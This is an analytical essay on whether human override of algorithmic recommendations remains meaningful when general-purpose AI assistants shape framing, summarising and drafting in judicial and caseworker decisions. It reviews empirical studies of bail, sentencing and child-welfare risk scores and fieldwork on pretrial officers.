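# Human discretion when an AI assistant shapes the whole workflow instead of one decision

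## How a risk score and an AI assistant enter a decision

Discretion is a person's freedom to choose among permissible actions. A judge may have discretion to release a defendant before trial or keep him in jail, and a caseworker may have discretion to open an investigation or close the file. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) recounts that American courts have used algorithms to inform bail decisions since at least the 1970s. These algorithms usually produce a risk score, a numerical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Risk scores suit the study of discretion because officials see a recommendation and either follow it or depart from it, and researchers can count the departures.

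Officials use assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot differently from risk scores. An official may ask the same assistant to summarise a file, frame the question the file raises, suggest possible answers and draft the decision. If the assistant has access to other software, it may also carry out the decision. It is unclear whether there is still a point in this work at which the official could be said to override the assistant, and whether findings about risk scores apply.

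Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, distinguish narrow tools from general-purpose assistants. A narrow tool does one defined task and returns a bounded output, such as a risk score. A general-purpose assistant uses a large language model, which learns from vast quantities of text to predict the next word, and it takes on many kinds of task that a user describes in ordinary language. Relins and Birks classify a system by its underlying model, so a product that only summarises asylum files still counts as general-purpose if a large language model does the summarising. They also argue that general-purpose AI undoes human review, which is a separate and more contestable claim. An agent is an assistant that produces text and also takes actions through software, such as sending a letter or updating a record.

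### A bail judge rules on a score

Bail judges in some American cities use the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. According to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, the project that supports courts in using the tool, the PSA draws on nine factors, including the defendant's age at arrest, any pending charge, earlier convictions and earlier failures to appear. Points from four of the factors produce a score for failure to appear, and points from seven produce a score for new arrest, both on a scale from 1 to 6. Points from five are totaled to determine whether a "violence flag" is present.

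The assessment gives the judge a prediction but, as APPR points out, does not recommend release or detention. The recommendation comes from a separate local policy, the Release Conditions Matrix, which matches scores to conditions of release. In a matrix from the City of New Orleans, pretrial staff use the two scores to look up a risk level from 1 to 5 and the recommendation for that level. Level 1 means release without supervision, level 2 release with administrative supervision, and level 3 release with standard supervision. A violence flag raises the defendant by one level, so two people with identical scores can receive different recommendations. Elsewhere, the highest scores lead to a recommendation to detain. Before ruling, the judge may also hear from the prosecution, the defence and victims, and read the arresting officer's report.

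Her ruling is a decision point, meaning an identifiable moment when a named person chooses among stated options. An override is a choice that departs from a recommendation the person has seen, as when the matrix recommends release and she orders detention. The override rate is the share of recommendations that people override.

The difference between a prediction and a recommendation matters because "override" has a clear meaning only where officials receive recommendations and keep the final say. McKay describes how Kentucky's legislature passed a law in June 2011 recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, which then meant scores from 0 to 13. The law made no recommendation for scores of 14 and above, so a judge with a high-risk defendant had a prediction but nothing to override. McKay uses the economist Alex Albright's spectrum of four arrangements: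 officials receive no algorithmic information, they receive predictions alone, they receive predictions with recommendations, or rules dictate the outcome.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write the tool's prediction as Ŷ_M = f(X), where X stands for the recorded characteristics of the case. The judge's own prediction is Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε), where U covers facts missing from the data, such as a defendant's remorse, and ε covers noise, such as the judge's fatigue. In reaching her final decision, D, she may also weigh matters other than risk. If R is the recommendation that the matrix derives from the tool's prediction, an override is any case in which D ≠ R. The pretrial report records R and the court's order records D, so a researcher can identify overrides without knowing anything about g. But comparing R and D doesn't show whether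 the judge read the risk differently or accepted the estimate and was more, or less, willing to run the risk.

### A tribunal judge signs a draft

In a hypothetical asylum appeal, a judge uses a general-purpose assistant to work through a long bundle of evidence. Her steps follow the training materials for UK immigration judges described in Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*.

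Before the hearing, the judge asks the assistant for an index of the evidence, then a summary of the bundle with a timeline of events, and then a list of the issues on which the parties disagree. The assistant uses that list to fill in part of a decision template. The judge holds the hearing, reaches her conclusions and completes the text, for which she has two weeks. Before signing, she may ask the assistant to check her decision against the evidence and the parties' arguments for anything she has left out. Her instructions are not to use the assistant for analysis, and she alone is responsible for the judgment.

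The assistant can shape work of this kind at five stages:

- **Framing** settles what the question is. For the tribunal judge, this is the list of disputed issues.
- **Summarising** settles which parts of the file reach the person who decides, and in what form. The index, the bundle summary and the timeline belong here.
- **Generating options** settles which answers she considers. Her instructions rule out asking the assistant how to decide the appeal, but suppose that the template has a set of standard findings from which she picks.
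- **Drafting** puts the decision and its reasons into words.
- **Execution** turns the decision into action: someone issues it and notifies the parties. In the illustration court staff do this. An agent could.

The stages need not come in this order, and in the illustration the summary precedes the list of issues.

Suppose the timeline dates the appellant's first mention of torture to two years after his arrival, and omits a letter in which he told a doctor about it within a month. The judge reads the timeline, notes the delay and doubts his account. Nobody has recommended that she doubt him, but she takes the delay from the timeline as a decision premise. This idea, from the American organisational theorist Herbert Simon, means a fact, value or framing that a person takes as given when choosing. HM Courts and Tribunals Service says the AI does not contribute to analysing or balancing evidence.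 That is true in this case only if choosing the events for a timeline does not count as analysis.

The omission can also affect later stages. If the assistant works from its own summary, the list of issues may treat the delay as undisputed, and the template will then have no heading for discussing the letter. Even the final check for omissions will miss the letter if the assistant compares the draft with the summary instead of the bundle. This arrangement, in which one assistant influences several stages of the same piece of work, is called pervasive mediation. The bail judge also relies on premises that other people supplied, including the charge and the police report, but her risk score arrives as a separate, labelled item.

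### What an override needs

An official can override a recommendation only if she can see it and is free to depart from it. Studying the override also requires a record of both the recommendation and her choice. The bail judge's case meets all of these conditions at a single decision point, while the tribunal judge's case meets them unevenly.

| Stage | Visible recommendation | Freedom to depart | Record of both |
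|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Missing: she sees a description of the dispute, with no advice attached | Present: she can add or reword an issue | Missing: nobody has to keep the first list |
| Summarising | Missing: an omitted letter leaves no gap on the page | Present, but she can use it only if she reads the bundle | Missing: a correction in her head leaves no trace |
| Generating options | Missing: she sees a menu with no preferred item | Present: she can write a finding of her own | Missing: the signed text does not show which findings the menu lacked |
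| Drafting | Partly present: she sees proposed wording, and the omission check makes definite suggestions | Present | Missing, unless the software saves versions |
| Execution | Present: a finished text awaits her signature | Present: she can refuse to sign | Partly missing: the signed decision survives, the assistant's version may not |

Freedom is the condition that official rules protect most firmly. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for material in their name and must always read the underlying documents. A newer position statement, reported in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output in judicial work and forbids AI tools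 to "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion". A judge who fully follows these rules will read the bundle and find the doctor's letter.

But the rules apply to sign-off, the formal act by which a person adopts a draft or authorises an action, and measuring sign-offs is a poor substitute for measuring overrides. The tribunal judge signs every decision she issues, so her signature doesn't show whether she completely rewrote the assistant's draft or changed nothing.

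An edit record, meaning a stored history of prompts, drafts, changes and approvals, would let a reader tell these cases apart. Under the 2025 guidance, judges have no duty to keep one and are not generally obliged to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary recommends that judges switch off the chat history in public chatbots where they can. Confidentiality is a good reason to do this, but it leaves less of a record. Judges can still choose to disclose their use of AI. Legal Futures quotes a tribunal judge, McNall, who did so in a decision while noting that he had no general obligation to. Such a disclosure shows that the judge used AI, but without the drafts a reader still cannot work out what he accepted and what he rejected.

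The check for omissions comes closest to the bail judge's situation. The assistant names a point that the draft fails to address, and the judge adds a paragraph or leaves the text alone. Both the suggestion and the response are definite, so if the software stored them, a researcher could compute an override rate for the check. However, the rate would cover only the points the assistant raised and would not account for the letter that never reached the timeline.

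In the notation of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the bail judge receives a recommendation R that is separate from her decision D. The assistant instead influences the tribunal judge within g, where she weighs a summary of X rather than X itself. For most of her work, there is no R to compare with D. There is also no easy outside standard for checking her work. A bail prediction can eventually be checked, at least for defendants whom the judge releases, because they either appear in court or don't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the legal correctness of an opinion is far harder to measure.

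### Three claims about the override

People who worry that AI assistants erode human discretion may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

They may mean that the override no longer exists because the work is organised so that a person who is free to refuse never faces a recommendation she can see. One such decision point is enough to refute this claim for the workflow in question. The tribunal judge's case does not support it, since the omission check and the finished draft both give her something definite to reject. An agent that acts without asking anyone would be a better example.

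They may mean that officials can still override the assistant, but that this power preserves less of their discretion. The tribunal judge can refuse to sign, but the timeline and the list of issues may already have settled much of what she would otherwise have decided herself. A researcher could test this by varying the summary or the list, leaving the official as free as before, and checking whether her decisions change. The override rate is not enough to tell, because a judge who accepts every draft may be following the assistant's lead or may have reached the same view on her own. It is also unclear what to compare her with, since clerks and lawyers summarised files for judges long before software did.

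Or they may mean that the override exists but researchers can no longer observe it. The tribunal judge may strike out half the draft and put the doctor's letter back, but if nobody saves the versions, an outsider will see only a signed decision. A good edit record would test this claim. If the saved drafts showed many departures from the assistant's version, officials were still using their discretion. If they showed almost none, missing records would not explain why researchers saw so few overrides, and it would remain unclear whether the officials agreed with the assistant or merely went along with it.

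The last two claims can both be true of the same judge, but they call for different remedies. A duty to save drafts would make her overrides visible but would not restore a letter she never saw. A compulsory "approve or reject" button would create a decision point where there was none, though there might be very little left to decide. Court statistics, fieldwork, experiments and software logs each capture a different part of this process, so any result has to be judged against each claim separately.

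## Statistical studies of judges and caseworkers who override risk scores

An override rate combines judges who disagree with the algorithm about the risk and judges who are more willing to accept it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a way to separate them, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm recommended detention for defendants with the highest score for new arrest and release for everyone else. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

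### A judge and an algorithm at the same release rate

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 go on to miss a court date or face a new arrest. Her misconduct rate is 17.5%. The algorithm would instead release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If 12 of those 80 would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate is 15%, and the judge's way of choosing raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

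Angelova and colleagues write this difference as ΔM_j = M_j − M_s(j), where M_j is the misconduct rate among the defendants judge j releases and M_s(j) is the rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. A judge who is stricter or more lenient than the tool's designers, but who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does, has a difference of zero however often she overrides it. A positive difference means her discretion made decisions less accurate than the algorithm's, and a negative difference means it made them more accurate.

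The method works because the law in that city gives bail judges a single aim, which is to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Judges may consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues say the method does not suit sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may properly pursue several aims at once.

The court's records also lack part of the comparison, because the judge detained some of the 80 people whom the algorithm would have freed, and nobody can observe how they would have behaved on release. The judge may have detained them because of something worrying that the score left out. If so, assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same score would make the algorithm look better than it is.

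Researchers can get around this problem because of how the court assigns judges. The court sits day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so among defendants who arrive at the same time, the choice of judge is close to chance. Economists call this quasi-random assignment. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so few outcomes are missing for their defendants in that range.

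Angelova and colleagues plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They draw a line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group were released. The estimate is 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those with a release recommendation. They repeat this at other cut-offs to produce a curve, which they use to find the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

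The result depends heavily on this extrapolation. If the researchers had ignored how judges were assigned and assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. The extrapolation is fairly short, though, since many judges release a high proportion of defendants. In a more cautious version, Angelova and colleagues extrapolate only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the rest. They still find that at least 87% of judges do worse than the algorithm.

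### Most judges did worse and a few did better

In Angelova and colleagues' main estimates, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper in 2025, and the abstract on the journal's website still includes the 90% and 10% results.

The working paper also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. This estimate is less precise than the 90% figure. Its standard error is 14.1 points, compared with 6.1, so the plausible range is roughly 41% to 97%.

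Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing every defendant would lower the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9% to 14.7%, but the total amount of misconduct would rise because more people would be released. Judges released 83% of defendants, so about 13 in every 100 people arrested were released and committed misconduct. Releasing all 100 would bring that to nearly 15. The finding shows how badly the judges chose whom to detain, but it doesn't support releasing everyone if the main concern is the number of new offences.

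Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court administrator therefore could not use override rates to find judges who misuse their discretion.

Judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The pretrial report gives them a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address and any aggravating factors that a pretrial officer noted. The officer can also recommend departing from the algorithm. Judges generally decide from this report before a video hearing that lasts less than five minutes. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the aggravating factors. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, which did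 not reduce misconduct.

In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because it covers only 62 judges. The gap in performance seems to reflect more than luck, because a judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

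### Sentencing judges with other aims

Sentencing is harder to study this way because judges care about more than the risk of a new offence. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in nonviolent felony sentencing in the early 2000s. A score below the cut-off led to a recommendation to divert the offender from jail or prison, but judges made the final decision.

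People who score just below the cut-off differ very little from people who score just above it, apart from the recommendation. Comparing the two groups, a method called regression discontinuity, therefore shows the recommendation's effect. In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison and received sentences about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended diversion.

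Stevenson and Doleac estimated the effect of the whole policy using difference-in-differences, which compared the change in outcomes for offenders the tool covered with the change for offenders it did not cover. In the online appendix to the published paper, they estimate that incarceration rose by 1 percentage point and reconviction within three years by 0.8 points, across 64,594 cases. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Judges had given shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the total hardly changed. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes an analysis of over 50,000 Virginia convictions in which low-risk offenders received markedly less jail time. That is consistent with little overall change if high-risk offenders received enough additional jail time to offset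 the reduction.

Age explains much of why the tool did so little for public safety. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. According to Stevenson and Doleac's working paper, the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Full compliance with its recommendations would have raised it by 15 points, but judges used their discretion to prevent most of that increase.

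Judges also used their discretion in other ways. The appendix compares defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, allowing for differences between judges. Young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than other defendants, and Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer. The data do not capture everything a judge sees in court, so the second figure is not a direct measure of prejudice. Both gaps come from judges' freedom to depart from the score, but only leniency towards the young has a recognised justification in sentencing practice.

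Virginia's tool was also weak. Given a random pair of people, one who reoffended and one who did not, it gave the higher score to the one who reoffended about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built their own model with more data and reached only 59%. Judges used the scores less over the years, perhaps because they had learned how poorly the scores predicted reoffending.

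Comparing Virginia with the bail study shows that whether an override is an error depends heavily on the standard used. A judge who gives a lenient sentence to a 20-year-old with a high risk score has made an error if the only goal is to prevent crime, but has sentenced him correctly if young people are less to blame for what they do.

### What a recommendation adds to a prediction

Most tools give judges a prediction and a recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which one affects their decisions. Kentucky is an exception because judges there already had predictions when a 2011 law added recommendations against money bail for lower-risk defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to test two theories. If recommendations affect judges only by informing them about risk, adding them to existing predictions should have no effect.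 If recommendations also change the consequences judges face for mistakes, judges should become more lenient wherever the law recommends leniency.

Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which began to receive a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Lenient decisions rose by 50% in the first group relative to the second. This figure overstates the effect of the recommendations, because the law that introduced them also required judges to consider the risk predictions, which some judges had been ignoring.

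To correct for this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation stays the same. The jump in judges' decisions at that boundary before and after the law implied that they had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. With that adjustment, the recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% for cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points in misdemeanour cases with no risk factors, where the score adds nothing a judge could not already see.

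A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report its first year of data. A clerk numbered cases in the order they came in, and court staff gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment only when the number was even. The two groups of arrested people were therefore alike apart from what the judge saw. In about 1,890 cases, judges made the following decisions:

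| Decision | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signed promise to return | 705 | 705 |
| Cash bond up to $1,000 | 132 | 130 |
| Cash bond over $1,000 | 106 | 113 |

The results clearly show no overall effect. Imai and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that the assessment made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, two effects that could partly cancel out in the totals.

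Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time. However, judges who saw no assessment made nearly the same decisions for people with similar scores, so most of the agreement must have come from judges and the tool assessing cases similarly rather than from reliance on the tool. The 30% override rate measured how often judges departed from the recommendation, but gave almost no indication of how much the tool had influenced them.

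The trial and the Kentucky study measured different effects, which may explain some of the gap between their results. The Dane County trial measured the effect of giving judges scores and a recommendation rather than neither, averaged over all cases, including the many in which the right decision was obvious. Albright's estimate of 30 to 40% for Kentucky applies to borderline cases. Kentucky's recommendation was also backed by statute, so judges there may have been responding to the legislature as much as to the algorithm.

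### Caseworkers with mistaken scores

A fault in a child-welfare tool let researchers see whether people override a score when it is wrong. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 the tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. Two models produce it. One predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home, and the other predicts whether somebody will report the family again. The worker sees the highest score either model gives any child in the case. If the removal score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

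For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the family's history, so the tool showed workers some scores that were too low or too high. After the county discovered the fault, Fogliato and colleagues could compare the score each worker saw with the correct one. Workers' decisions had moved closer to the tool's assessments after its introduction, but workers were less likely to follow a mistaken score, and they generally caught cases in which the score understated the risk. There was a slight tendency to defer to the tool when closing a case needed a supervisor's approval. Racial and economic disparities stayed about the same after the tool was introduced, and they were much smaller than they would have been if the county had followed the algorithm alone.

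This is the most encouraging evidence for human oversight among these studies. However, many of the errors were mild, and Fogliato and colleagues defined an error by comparison with the tool's own corrected score, which could also be wrong about a child. The workers were also able to notice errors because they had heard the call or read what the caller reported, and could open the family's records themselves. The same fault would be much harder to catch if a single assistant had produced the score and also summarised the call and the records.

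### The evidence on risk scores in 2026

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have so far had, at most, modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They find frequent overrides and no sign that judges rely too heavily on the tools. Earlier simulations had predicted much larger effects. One by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that releasing defendants according to an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7%, but it replaced the judges' decisions with the algorithm's, while in real courts judges still make the decisions.

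The bail study's 90% figure does not settle the case against human discretion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report a 2025 analysis of the Dane County trial, in which Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the assessment's recommendations produced more errors than judges deciding alone, partly because the assessment recommended cash bail too often. Whether an override improves a decision evidently depends on the tool as well as the judge.

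Nearly all the good evidence comes from the United States and concerns a handful of tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Viljoen and colleagues' review of 22 studies, which found small falls in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's own review leaves out AI for legal research and document drafting, so its reassuring conclusion about over-reliance applies only to judges who see a labelled score beside a file they can read themselves.

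### What an override measure assumes

These studies differ in method, but each starts from a recommendation or score and a decision that somebody wrote down.

| Study | What the official sees | What the record shows | Standard for a good decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues, mid-Atlantic bail | Release or detain | Whether the defendant went free before trial | No missed court date and no new arrest |
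| Stevenson and Doleac, Virginia sentencing | Whether to divert from jail or prison | Incarceration and length of sentence | No new felony conviction within three years |
| Albright, Kentucky bail | No money bail, for low and moderate scores | Whether the judge set money bail | Not needed to show that decisions changed |
| Imai and colleagues, Dane County bail | Signed promise, small cash bond or large cash bond | Which of the three the judge chose | No missed court date, new crime or violent crime |
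| Fogliato and colleagues, Allegheny County hotline | A score from 1 to 20 | Whether the worker sent the case for investigation | The tool's corrected score |

These studies all assume there is one recommendation to compare with the decision. The tribunal judge receives several outputs from her AI assistant, and she might accept three and reject a fourth. A researcher could count that as one override or a quarter of one, and the two methods would give different override rates for the same behaviour.

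The second assumption is that the record shows a single choice and that the official made it. This is not quite true even for bail. Angelova and colleagues count defendants who stay in jail because they cannot pay bail as detained, arguing that setting high bail is usually detention in practice. A judge who expected the defendant to find the money may therefore appear to have overridden a release recommendation. The problem is much larger for a written judgment, because the judge also decides whom to believe and which evidence to discuss, while a field marked "allowed" or "dismissed" records only the outcome of the appeal.

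Judging whether overrides are good or bad also requires an agreed outcome to measure them against. Bail decisions have one, at least where the law limits judges to considering the risk of misconduct. Overrides in Virginia are harder to judge because officials have several legitimate aims. The written work that AI assistants help with is harder still to judge, since a letter to a benefits claimant can be accurate but needlessly harsh.

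The last assumption matters most for a general-purpose assistant. In all five settings, the tool's output was fixed before the official decided. The bail algorithm would have given a defendant the same score whichever judge he saw, so Angelova and colleagues could rerun its recommendations across every case and compare them with each judge's decisions.

An assistant's output also depends on what the user has typed. A caseworker who asks for "a letter refusing this claim" has decided before any draft exists, but if she signs the letter unchanged, a count of overrides would treat her as deferring completely to the machine. Another caseworker may reject four drafts by asking for something different each time, then sign the fifth. She exercised discretion throughout, but the final letter would match the fifth draft and no override would be counted. Even a perfect record of outputs and decisions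 would therefore be misleading without the prompts. There is also no single "assistant alone" baseline to replace the algorithm's, because what the assistant would have written depends on who was asking.

The statistical studies cannot test the claim that AI assistants eliminate the override, because all of them examine settings where an override clearly exists. They are more useful for assessing the claim that officials remain free to refuse but have less real discretion.

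### Blame as well as information

Albright explains the Kentucky result by arguing that a recommendation reduces the consequences a judge faces for visible mistakes. If a defendant commits a violent crime after a judge releases him without money bail, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. Judges in Virginia described the same worry in interviews with Stevenson and Doleac. A judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

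This may explain an odd result from Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders. The tool could only authorise longer sentences, and only for people with high scores, but sentences fell overall after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient from political criticism. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct barely changed, so the judges probably followed the recommendations because ignoring a warning had become riskier for them, not because they had become better at using the tool.

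None of these researchers observed blame directly, and Kentucky's judges may have felt that they ought to do what the legislature recommended. In a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright uses the broader phrase "changing the cost of certain decisions". This phrase fits the evidence better because it covers a sense of duty as well as a fear of criticism.

This mechanism requires only a suggestion from a source that other people recognise and some way for them to find out whether the official followed it, so it could work without a numerical score. An assistant that a court service supplies to its own judges could meet both conditions. If it drafts a dismissal of an appeal, a judge who disagrees may have to explain why she knew better, and if she is wrong, the draft will count against her. The draft could therefore influence her decision without changing her mind about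 the evidence. A summary could offer a similar excuse, since a judge who overlooks a doctor's letter can point out that the official timeline left it out.

But the effect may be weaker for assistants, or even reversed. Judges in England and Wales generally need not keep their drafts or disclose their use of AI, and a draft that nobody else knows about gives a judge little protection. If the draft cites a case that does not exist, admitting that it came from a chatbot may make the judge look worse. The effect should therefore depend on who supplied the assistant, what the record shows and how much the public trusts such tools. The risk-score studies did not vary any of these.

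These studies do suggest that procedure affects how much workers defer to a tool. In Allegheny County, workers showed signs of undue deference where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the tool. If an agency made its staff justify every change to an AI draft, researchers would have a much better record of overrides, but staff would have a reason to make fewer of them.

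## Fieldwork on decisions made before the risk score reaches the judge

Even with risk scores, the override may never have been a single moment. Riley (2024) gives good evidence for this in *Overriding (In)justice*. She interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services and observed eight jurisdictions. She found that research tends to treat the pretrial process as one judge's decision at one point in time, when many people in fact shape it. If so, an assistant that influences several stages of a decision is less new than it looks, and the simple picture of one bail judge making one decision comes partly from how researchers chose to study bail.

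Riley first interviewed 26 supervisors and data analysts across 11 states by video. She then focused on Virginia, where every pretrial agency used the same tool under the same state department, so differences between agencies could not come from different software. This tool informed bail decisions and is separate from the sentencing score that Stevenson and Doleac studied. She interviewed 48 people in Virginia, including 16 public defenders but only one judge. She also shadowed pretrial officers, attended bail hearings and visited two jails.

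### How a defendant gets a score

The Virginia tool required an interview in jail, and correctional officers had to bring the defendant to it. Pretrial staff told Riley that some correctional officers never passed on the offer of an interview, and suspected them of reporting refusals to save themselves the trouble. Other officers asked defendants whether they wanted to talk to the agency without explaining why they might want to. Pretrial officers could also decide that a defendant was too intoxicated or hostile to interview. Without an interview there was no score, and a judge might take a missing score as a sign that the defendant had refused to cooperate.

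If the interview went ahead, the officer had to turn the answers into entries. One officer said that "employed" meant working 20 hours a week, taxed or not, or being the main carer for a child or adult. A colleague in the same agency told Riley that the threshold was 30 hours and that odd jobs did not count. Only the first officer would have counted a defendant who did 25 hours a week of casual building work as employed. "History of drug abuse" was similarly vague, because the manual listed past treatment as a sign of it but did not say how far back to look.

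The tool assigned points to the entries and converted the total into a risk level. A grid called the Praxis then combined the risk level with the type of charge to produce a recommendation. These steps were mechanical, but an officer could work backwards from the result. One told Riley that when a defendant was close to the line, "I will go back and play with it", changing the entries for employment or drug abuse to see whether the recommendation moved. It usually did not, but when it did, the officer sometimes kept the change if it seemed legitimate.

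The Public Safety Assessment, the bail judge's tool, needs no interview and so avoids some of these problems. But somebody still has to decide which local offences count as violent. A pretrial manager in another state told Riley that some counties received finished scores, while others worked from raw data with little guidance. A defendant's score may therefore depend on who enters his details. Kentucky gets more uniform results by calculating its scores in state-run call centres.

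### How the recommendation reaches the court

Pretrial officers send the court a report with the defendant's criminal history, the entries in the risk tool and the tool's recommendation. In Virginia, an officer who disagreed with the tool could record a different staff recommendation and justify it in a short paragraph. State guidelines limited these overrides to 15% of recommendations. Some officers got around the limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances in the report without formally overriding the tool's recommendation.

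Officers gave Riley different reasons for intervening. Some thought the tool defined danger too narrowly, since it predicted missed court dates and new arrests but not the chance that a homeless heroin user would die of an overdose. Others worried about blame. One recommended against bond for people charged with rape so that the judge would have to take responsibility for releasing them: "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me". This is more direct evidence of blame-shifting than the court data provided, though it concerns officers rather than judges. One agency printed a disclaimer on its reports that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect the opinions of its staff.

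Interventions like these make the override rate harder to interpret. Suppose the tool recommends release, the pretrial officer recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant. A researcher who has only the tool's recommendation would count this as agreement, while one who has only the officer's would count it as an override.

Where there was no formal override procedure, staff found other ways to influence judges. One interviewee described a head of pretrial services who brought cake to the judges' meetings and had arranged for her supervisors' written narratives to be included in the case documents. In Kentucky, officers prepare investigative reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug use, and these reports give them considerable room to persuade a judge to depart from the score. Centralised scoring may therefore move some discretion to a later stage rather than remove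 it.

### Which interventions leave a record

Riley calls all of these actions overrides. This is broader than the usual sense, since an officer who changes the employment entry alters the recommendation before the judge sees it. Riley's taxonomy describes each action along four dimensions:

- **Formality** is the extent to which rules, policies or conventions govern the action.
- **Traceability** is whether a record of it exists and identifies the officer.
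- **Observability** is who can see it happen, such as a judge or the public.
- **Enforceability** is whether it breaks an explicit rule.

Applying traceability to her examples shows how little of this activity a count of overrides would pick up.

| Action | What the record is likely to show |
|---|---|
| A correctional officer discourages an interview | No score, and perhaps a note that the defendant declined |
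| An officer applies a personal definition of "employed" | The entry, but not the definition behind it |
| An officer changes entries to see what happens | The final entries, unless the software also logs earlier ones |
| An officer formally overrides the tool | The staff recommendation and a written reason |
| An officer stresses aggravating facts in the report | The text, but no formal override |
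| A manager cultivates the judges | Nothing about the relationship, though any written narrative survives |

Only the formal override resembles what statisticians count, and the guideline distorts even that count. If officers in an agency disagreed with the tool in 30% of cases, the guideline still gave them a reason to record overrides in no more than 15%.

### Judges who ignored the recommendation

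Data on the judge's own decisions can also be misleading. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) studied a sentencing instrument that Pennsylvania introduced in July 2020. It added up points for factors such as age, gender and prior convictions to give a score from 0 to 18. After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had decided not to show judges the score. For low-risk and high-risk defendants, the sentencing form displayed "Additional Information", meaning the judge should consider ordering a background report. For everyone else, it displayed "NA".

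Pruss interviewed 23 officials, including 15 judges, and found that almost none of the judges used the instrument. Two consulted it regularly, but neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Several asked her to show them where it appeared on the form. Another didn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The judges ignored the instrument mainly because they had settled habits about ordering reports and saw no reason to change them. Distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason, and some of the judges were enthusiastic about other risk tools. The commission's own analysis also found that the instrument had no effect on sentencing.

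Suppose one of these judges orders a report in every case and another never does. Whenever the recommendation is "Additional Information", the first will seem to follow it and the second to override it, although neither has read it. Comparing the recommendation with the decision identifies an override only if the judge noticed the recommendation, which cannot be confirmed from the form.

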